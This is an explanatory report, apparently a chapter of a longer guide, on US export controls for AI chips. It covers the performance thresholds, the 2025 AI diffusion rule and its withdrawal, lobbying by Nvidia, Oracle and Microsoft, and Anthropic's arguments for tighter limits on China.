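# How AI Developers and Chipmakers Lobby over Semiconductor Export Controls

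## What do chip export controls restrict, and how do companies try to change them?

Semiconductor export controls are rules that bar companies from sending certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, mainly to keep those chips from China. The rules affect billions of dollars in sales and where large data centres are built, and the companies most affected lobby over them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has campaigned for looser limits, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants tighter ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the large cloud companies have mostly sought freedom to supply US allies and the Gulf states.

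### From chip designer to AI developer

Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. An ordinary computer's central processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built for computer graphics, performs the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits matrix arithmetic far better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia then adapted its GPUs to AI. From 2017 the company added circuits called tensor cores. Each first-generation core could multiply two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third grid in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. A 16-bit number is stored as 16 binary digits. Numbers with fewer digits are less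 exact but quicker to process, and AI models tolerate the lost precision well. The speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.43 years, so a fixed speed limit in an export rule falls further behind the best chips every year.

Nvidia designs its chips, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, and server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and HPE mount them in servers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from a server builder, and others through middlemen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides these middlemen into a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and a much more scattered network of small resellers around the world. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle install the servers in their data centres and rent out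 the computing power to AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which use it to train models. Some firms have several of these roles. Google and Amazon, for instance, design AI chips, rent out computing power and develop their own models.

Governments that want to slow a rival's AI programme have few places to intervene other than chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but a large training run needs thousands of physical chips. Ansari (2026) gives the standard reasoning in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: computing power is detectable, because it takes big buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a state can withhold the chips; and quantifiable, because operations per second are a rough measure of what a buyer can do. Ansari also points out that the controls depend on somebody being able to check where a chip goes after its sale, but provide no way to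 do so.

### Who grants permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A licence permits a particular sale, often with conditions. Under the application rules in force in August 2026, a company that wants to export AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the combined processing performance of the goods, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order.

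Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. American law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment as if it were an American good. The rules also cover resales, but Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia or a server builder is responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. If a deal has warning signs, the seller must inquire and may not protect itself by avoiding the answer. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American officials can rarely trace the chips through a foreign company's records without help from its government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, also has limited funding. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it for fiscal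 year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald expect would still fall short.

Much of the lobbying concerns the review policy, which sets whether officials should lean toward approving or denying license applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, they approve by default. Under case-by-case review, they have no default and judge each sale on its facts.

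The choice of review policy affects whether companies apply for a license at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved China sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused. Under the new policy, an applicant must certify, among other things, that the export will not delay orders for American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled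 chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This is best read as an upper bound on how much the change loosens the controls, because officials may still reject any given sale.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The first controls aimed at AI chips as a class came on 7 October 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and Americans' help to advanced chip factories in China. BIS justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. It also wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes it hard for sellers to tell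 which goods will be put to military use. A control on known military buyers would therefore miss many of the cases that worried the government. BIS put most licence applications for China under a presumption of denial.

A chip fell under the 2022 limits only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, and sold them in China. A year later BIS concluded that chips outside its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it rewrote the test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Connection speed disappeared from the definition. In its place BIS put total processing performance (TPP), which it defines as

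TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 in the formula is there because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Advertised speeds already include that doubling, so TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the main threshold. A chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers also advertise for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips many of the zeros.

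BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The table shows both measures for the H100, Nvidia's flagship chip when the first set of controls appeared, and the H20, which Nvidia made for China after the second set. Both chips have a die of about 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Status under the October 2023 thresholds |
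|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled, at 3.3 times the main threshold |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | Not controlled |

The H20 fell below both the 4,800 threshold and the rule's lower band for data-centre chips of middling power. Exporters may send chips in that band to China if they notify BIS first and it raises no objection within 25 days. The band begins at a TPP of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for the first test, and its density is about a tenth too low for the second. Nvidia plainly designed the chip to fit the text of the rule, which was lawful, and the H20 needed no licence for China until the government imposed a separate requirement in 2025.

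The density threshold also makes it harder to avoid the controls by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,978, far below 4,800, and a Chinese buyer could order eight times as many and wire them together. But each chip would keep the H100's density of 19.4, and the strictest control covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more. Cutting the H100 into ten would bring each chip below 1,600 and out of the rule altogether, but the buyer would have to connect still more chips. Neither TPP nor density takes account of memory. The H20 can read its memory faster than the H100 can, which helps a good deal when a trained model is generating responses for users, and the January 2026 policy on the H200 limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

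In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including the Gulf states, after learning that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Applications for most of those countries receive a presumption of approval. A presumption of denial applies to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to any company headquartered there or with a parent company there, even if the chips would go elsewhere. The rule did not cover renting time on chips in someone else's data centre, but BIS asked cloud companies for their views on regulating it. In January 2025 BIS went further with the AI diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers of access. The next administration withdrew that rule before companies had to comply.

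### How companies press their case

The most visible way companies try to change export controls is by submitting written comments. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a rule, it usually invites the public to respond. Anyone can read the responses, though companies may remove business secrets from the public copy. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, which it grouped into 78 topics and answered one by one in its 2023 rule. Commenters complained that only a handful of specialists could understand the controls, and that companies would give up lawful sales out of caution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would fill the gap. In response, BIS simplified the performance formula and replaced a vague catch-all clause with a list of named categories. It rejected a six-month delay because that would have let Chinese buyers stockpile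 equipment. The 2023 rule also extended the controls to more chips and more countries. On this evidence, comments can make a rule clearer and cheaper to follow, but they did not change its purpose. BIS then received 41 comments on the 2023 rule.

Public comments may come too late to shape a rule before it takes effect, because Congress exempted BIS from the requirement that most federal agencies publish a proposal and hear objections first. The 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment took effect the day they were released, and comments were due two months later. A company that wants to influence a rule beforehand has to reach officials another way, such as through the bureau's technical advisory committees, which include industry specialists. BIS consulted these committees before the 2022 rule and says it "engaged extensively" with them when it revised the chip thresholds for 2023. This was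 sensible, since the engineers who know how to measure a chip mostly work for companies that make or buy them, but it gave interested firms an early chance to give their views on the thresholds that would determine what they could sell. Companies also meet privately with officials at the Commerce Department, the White House and elsewhere for the same purpose, and these meetings leave fewer written records.

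Trade associations such as the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents a wider range of technology firms, lobby alongside their members. An association can make an argument that no single company wants to sign. Associations are less useful when their members disagree, as a chipmaker and a cloud company may well do over who should get scarce chips first. Companies also argue in public, through blog posts, newspaper articles, speeches and testimony to Congress, to persuade voters as well as legislators and their staff.

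Congress can overrule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by statute, but a separate bill on chip exports has to compete with other business for time, and most such bills never reach a final vote. Sponsors therefore look for a larger bill that is sure to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. The House and Senate each write a version, and members try to add their own measures in committee or on the floor. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text, which each chamber votes on as a whole. A president who dislikes one provision can stop it only by vetoing the entire bill. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, passed this way as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, as BIS notes.

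Lobbyists have several chances to add a measure to the NDAA or remove one. Removing a measure is often easier because a small group of senior members negotiates the final bill, largely in private. An opponent who persuades a few of them can defeat a provision that has already passed one chamber.

### What lobbying disclosures show, and what they leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. In each report, the company estimates its total lobbying costs to the nearest $10,000 and lists the subjects it lobbied on, usually with bill numbers. It also names its lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Outside lobbying firms file separate reports for each client. The company's total should already include what it paid these firms, so adding the amounts from their reports would count that money twice.

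Nvidia's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025 is a typical example. According to a summary by Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, the company spent $1.9 million and named two bills related to exports: the Chip Security Act, which deals with checks on where exported chips end up, and the House version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The summary lists five in-house lobbyists, one of them newly hired from the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, and three outside firms. The $1.9 million also covers lobbying on quantum computing, energy, workforce development and competition policy. The law does not require a company to divide its spending by issue, so nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much went to lobbying on export controls, and a rise in the total may just as easily reflect lobbying on antitrust as on a chip bill.

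A company also does not have to state in its lobbying reports which side it took. Two firms with opposite aims can list the same bill and describe it in the same words, so a reader has to learn their positions from letters, comments and public statements. The reports name the agencies lobbyists contacted but not the officials they met. Formal comments on a rule do not count as lobbying contacts, nor do articles, speeches or advertisements addressed to the public.

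The largest omission from lobbying disclosures is lobbying by top executives. The law treats employees as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who sees the president several times in a quarter will normally fall well short of that share, so the company does not have to list the executive as a lobbyist or disclose the meetings.

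## What was the AI diffusion rule, and who fought it?

The AI diffusion rule was the Biden administration's attempt to control where companies could build large AI data centres with American chips. Earlier controls had focused on China and countries through which Chinese companies might obtain chips. The new rule required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and set numerical limits for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule.

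### The problem its authors meant to solve

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is mainly about how AI models could be misused. It cites assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could serve foreign militaries, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A hostile government could get such a model by obtaining enough chips to train one, or by stealing the weights of an existing one. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone running a copy needs them. Controls on shipments to China did not fully prevent either, since smugglers could buy chips in a third country and thieves could take weights from a poorly guarded data centre abroad.

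The administration also wanted to keep the industry American. The White House wrote in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". These aims conflict to some extent. Selling chips freely spreads American technology, but it also lets the biggest data centres move to wherever power and capital are cheapest. The rule was a compromise that left small orders and close allies almost free of limits and restricted large clusters of chips everywhere else. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes it as an effort to set the export and security terms for the whole market in powerful AI, a much more ambitious goal than keeping chips from one rival.

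### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) divides the world into three groups through its exemptions and review policies. Nearly everyone who argued about the rule called these groups "tiers", though the word never appears in its text.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Ten of the allies were in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers in Tier 1 could get unlimited chips without a licence. The White House's summary, "no restrictions", slightly overstated this, because buyers had to meet conditions. Both the buyer and its headquarters had to be in Tier 1 countries, so an Emirati company planning a large data centre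 in Germany would still have needed permission. The buyer also had to certify that it would not resell the chips outside the group, or rent them to a company from outside it for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to these places and to companies based there, wherever those companies operated.

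Every other country was in Tier 2, and most of the controversy was about these countries. Before 2025, companies could ship AI chips to some of them, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, without a licence. Under the new rule, BIS would presume approval only until the chips it licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027 reached a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. After that it would refuse. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% if it promised Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones.

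Small buyers could avoid the licence process, and their chips did not count towards the national cap. The White House described this exception as covering orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The legal text was stricter. It limited each buyer to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year from all sellers combined, and a parent company and its subsidiaries shared one allowance. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Even so, 30 unrelated buyers using their full allowances could have imported more in one year than the national cap allowed in three years.

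Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives its size in chips:

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
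| One approved national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The official round numbers are therefore right for the H100. But the caps limited processing performance, so a country buying chips twice as fast as the H100 could have bought only half as many.

### Approved operators

The last two rows of the table show that a Tier 2 country's 50,000-chip cap covered only the combined holdings of buyers without special approval. A company that met strict security standards could apply to become a "validated end user". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that an approved company's chips would no longer count against the national cap. By 2027 one such company could have held more than six times the basic allowance of the country where it operated.

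The rule offered two kinds of approval. National approval was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3 and covered one host country, subject to the ceilings in the table. Universal approval was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. It suited the big cloud companies because it let them build in many countries on one authorisation, and BIS was to decide on complete applications within 30 days. A company with universal approval could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, with no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

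Under universal approval, an American cloud company with chips equal to a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. A competitor with 200,000 chips could put only 14,000 in the same country. Because the limits were percentages, the largest companies could place the most chips abroad, although a smaller company could apply for national approval instead.

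The rule set demanding security conditions. An outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud services that hold sensitive US government data. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they could show that chips had stayed in the country. The rule suggested verifying their location by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

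### Model weights

The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Developers could still publish weights for anyone to download. The threshold would rise whenever somebody published a model as capable as the controlled ones, presumably because restricting a closed model achieves little once an equally good one is freely available.

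BIS would presume denial for any recipient based outside Tier 1. A developer from a Tier 1 country could store weights in a secure data centre in Tier 2 and sell access to the model there, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. But an approved operator could not train one of these models in Tier 2 without permission. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, could use no more than a quarter of the operations used to train the original. Under these terms, a company could build a very large data centre in Poland or the UAE if it used the site mostly to run models rather than train new frontier ones.

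### Objections to any worldwide limit

Oracle attacked the plan before the public had seen it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck compared it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. He predicted that the plan would hand most of the world's advanced AI projects to China, give foreign chip designers an opening, and endanger the American lead in cloud computing. A second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), followed on 5 January and called the rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad".

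*NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* came out on the day of the release. In it, Ned Finkle, who ran Nvidia's government affairs, objected that the rule would "control technology worldwide", including technology already common in gaming computers. He also praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to such policies. The complaint about gaming computers is weak, because the rule let companies send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside Tier 3 without a licence, even if the chips were fast enough to fall under the control.

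Nvidia also complained about the process. *Nvidia says new Biden AI rules undermine US interests* (Combs, 2025) quotes Finkle's charge that officials had "drafted in secret" a document of more than 200 pages. The White House replied in effect that it had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and allies. Both accounts are partly right. The public had no formal chance to comment before publication, but Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Glueck's January post showed Oracle had learned a good deal about the draft.

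Two trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking equipment, also sent a letter of complaint to President Biden, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). Some opponents were outside the chip industry. A public comment on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that American developers need users all over the world because they learn from how people use their models. On that view, even a generous limit on the spread of models does harm.

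These critics all predicted that foreign buyers who could not get enough American chips would get Chinese ones. Some pointed to drones, saying Chinese manufacturers took over the world drone market after Washington restricted American exports. The comparison holds only if Chinese companies can make enough good AI chips to supply foreign buyers as well as China. Because the rule never came into force, nobody could observe what Tier 2 buyers would have done under it.

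### Objections to the tiers

Microsoft was willing to accept some worldwide rules. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, published *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which asked the new administration to change the rule. Globes' *Microsoft* (2025), an article in the Israeli business press, quotes his main requests, which were to abolish the second tier and the numerical caps but keep the "qualitative security standards" and the restrictions on how customers could use AI.

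Smith argued that caps undermine trust. A government planning its AI industry needs to know that it can still buy chips and computing power in five years, and a cap makes it doubt that, even if the cap is well above what the country needs today. The post named Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as Tier 2 countries. GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft and other large technology companies have major data-centre interests in them. Microsoft would very likely have qualified for universal approval, which would have exempted it from the national caps but not from the 7% and 25% limits. Its proposal would therefore have removed the parts of the rule that hurt its business most and kept security standards that a large company can meet more easily than a small one.

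Smith still had a point about the tiers. Tier 2 included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, among them Poland and Greece, which are also in NATO. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, made a similar criticism and warned of a slow drift away from American control. It also said that the rule's control on model weights gave Tier 2 countries a reason to prefer openly published models, which were exempt, and that China was the most prolific contributor of such models. This is a stronger objection than the one about chips, because anyone can copy an open model at almost no cost, while Chinese chips have to be manufactured.

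Defenders of the rule answered that the limits would affect few buyers. The White House wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, were small enough to need no licence, and that these buyers would get chips faster than before. Countries that wanted more chips could sign an agreement, and companies could seek approval. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, said the policy took account of allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI. Anthropic supported the rule in a submission to the government.

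The defenders were probably right that a hospital or a university would hardly have noticed the caps, but a government that hoped to host one of the world's largest data centres would have depended on decisions in Washington for years. The rule's drafters intended that dependence because it gave them a way to demand better security. Whether this leverage was worth the resentment depends on how likely each country was to let chips or model weights reach China, yet the lists and caps treated Switzerland the same as the UAE.

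### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Its statement, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), gave three reasons: the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" in its place. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explains that Kessler also told BIS staff not to enforce the rule and that a formal notice of rescission would come later; the notice took 18 months.

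BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In one, BIS warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use their chips to train AI models in certain prohibited ways. In another, it advised companies on how to prevent diversion. In the third, it told companies that dealing in China's own advanced chips could break a long-standing American ban on handling goods connected with an export violation. Critics of the diffusion rule had said it would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. BIS removed the rule and, with this guidance, also made buying Chinese chips legally risky.

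The long delay in formally repealing the rule left companies unsure which parts of it still applied, including the part on chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that these sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence before then, although Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

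### What came instead

The first substitute for the diffusion rule was the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025. It offers government support to groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications abroad as a package. *Promoting the Stack*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls it in some ways an alternative to the diffusion rule, but one devoted entirely to promoting exports. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on it that October (Federal Register, 2025).

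According to the commentary *US forges stricter AI export controls, rejects Biden's complex framework* (2026), officials were drafting a worldwide system in March 2026 that would require foreign buyers of more than 1,000 GPUs to get clearance in advance. Larger purchases would require investment in the United States and an agreement between governments. If that description is accurate, the administration had moved back toward the kind of rule it had denounced ten months earlier.

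The rule that BIS finally issued in November 2026 has no such system. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, along with an exception that lets manufacturers move chips between countries during production. It restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for several dozen countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a risk of diversion. Exporters don't need a licence to supply American-owned companies in those five countries, but they have to report the sales.

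The November rule also covers remote access, which the 2023 controls did not. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another Tier 3 country. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. By the end of 2026 the United States was therefore licensing sales according to the risk that chips or computing power would reach China, and no longer capped the quantity sold to friendly countries.

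### How much the lobbying mattered

The companies made many of the same arguments to Presidents Biden and Trump, but only Trump gave way. Oracle attacked the framework in December 2024 and again in January, but the Biden administration published it anyway. BIS delayed compliance for 120 days, which left the decision to the Trump administration. The companies saw the opening and appealed to Trump and his allies. Nvidia's statement praised Trump, and Microsoft's post began by agreeing with Vice President Vance. *America Last*, a third Oracle post (Glueck, 2025), assured "China hawks" that the industry shared their goal of beating China.

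Still, a new president did not make repeal certain. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), written a few weeks after the inauguration, noted that the rule appeared to have support in both parties and that Biden officials said they had consulted the incoming team. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* said enough of the rule was likely to survive that companies should start preparing. The administration therefore still had a decision to make between January and May, and the companies lobbied hard in those months. The reasons BIS eventually gave were close to theirs, which suggests that the lobbying may have influenced the decision, but an administration that had already made up its mind could have borrowed the same reasons to justify itself.

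The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule's withdrawal two days before formal comments were due, so the 67 comments in its docket (BIS, 2025) can't have decided the matter. If companies changed the outcome, they did it through public campaigns and private meetings.

The change of president probably explains most of the result. Without it the rule would very likely have taken effect in May, perhaps with amendments. Lobbying may well have persuaded the new administration to scrap the rule instead of revising it, which was closer to what Nvidia and Oracle wanted than to Microsoft's proposal. But foreign governments had protested too, and a published table of caps would have left the president less to offer in the tariff negotiations then under way. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement might become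 part of those negotiations, and the administration soon began agreeing to chip sales with individual Gulf states.

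## Why does Anthropic want stricter controls?

Anthropic supported the diffusion rule that Nvidia and Oracle attacked, and it has asked for tighter limits on China ever since. It expects AI to become powerful enough within a few years to change the military balance between countries, and thinks whoever has the most computing power will probably build such AI first. China depends heavily on American chips because it can't yet make enough good ones. Anthropic argues that the United States should keep its chips from China because a wide lead for democracies would make the world safer and give developers time to work on safety.

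Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made most of this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, and Amodei wanted to rebut the idea that this undermined the controls. Anthropic developed the argument in two submissions to the government that spring and in a paper in May 2026.

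### How soon powerful AI will arrive

In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as an office worker does, and work on their own for days or weeks. In its May 2026 paper, *2028* (2026), Anthropic expected such systems to have arrived by 2028.

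Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to that paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He complained that people in the field have told him since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away, and that Amodei's date had moved from 2026 to 2028. The second complaint is doubtful, since a system that arrives in 2027 will also have arrived by 2028.

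Ding's better objection is that countries may take decades to make use of powerful AI once it exists. Anthropic wrote that a regime could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding had studied how electricity changed armed forces, and found that the change took decades and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics.

How fast AI spreads probably depends on the use. An army that wants AI to run its supply system has to reorganise thousands of people, while a hacking unit needs little more than a model and some targets. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that progress had been drastically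 faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build new models. Ding had accepted that such a process could make AI different from electricity. Even so, there is better evidence that powerful models will arrive soon than that they will quickly shift power between states, and the case for urgent controls depends on both claims.

### Whether computing power decides who leads

Amodei believes chips matter because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. In an example he invented, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei argued that when better methods make each level cheaper, developers spend the savings on stronger models, so DeepSeek's success did not show that chips mattered less. In his example, each tenfold increase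 in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a method that doubles efficiency adds about 6. If labs with $100 million and $10 million both adopt it, they reach about 66% and 46%, still 20 points apart.

Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's cost savings were exceptional. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and he thought DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, was about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier. By those estimates, V3 would have been on trend if it had cost one-eighth as much to train as the American models.

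The same fourfold rate limits what chip controls can achieve. Suppose a lab has a tenth of its rival's computing power but learns every new method at the same time. Efficiency gains of fourfold a year make up a tenfold shortage in about 20 months, so the lab reaches its rival's present level about 20 months later, or sooner if it gets more chips. On these assumptions, controls can only delay China. In 2026 Anthropic said it hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is modest enough to be consistent with this estimate.

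Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more computing power. But in December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they would have fallen below the threshold in the diffusion rule's control on model weights, which Anthropic had supported.

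Both statements can be true if chips matter most for research. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic had argued that labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which take chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

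(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If two labs have equal labour but one has a tenth of the other's computing power, the lab with less computing power progresses about 0.35 times as fast (0.1^0.45). The exponent is rough, but a shortage of chips would slow even a lab with excellent researchers. It would slow a lab more if AI systems did the research, because they need chips to run. A country's total stock of chips would then matter more than the size of its largest training run.

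A lab that lacks chips can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argues that distillation and evasion of the chip rules have kept Chinese labs only several months behind, despite the controls. This view is hard to test, because Anthropic credits the controls when Chinese labs struggle and blames loopholes when they do well. Anthropic replies that distillation also requires a minimum amount of computing power, which is surely true, but China may easily be able to meet that minimum.

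### Whether China can make enough chips

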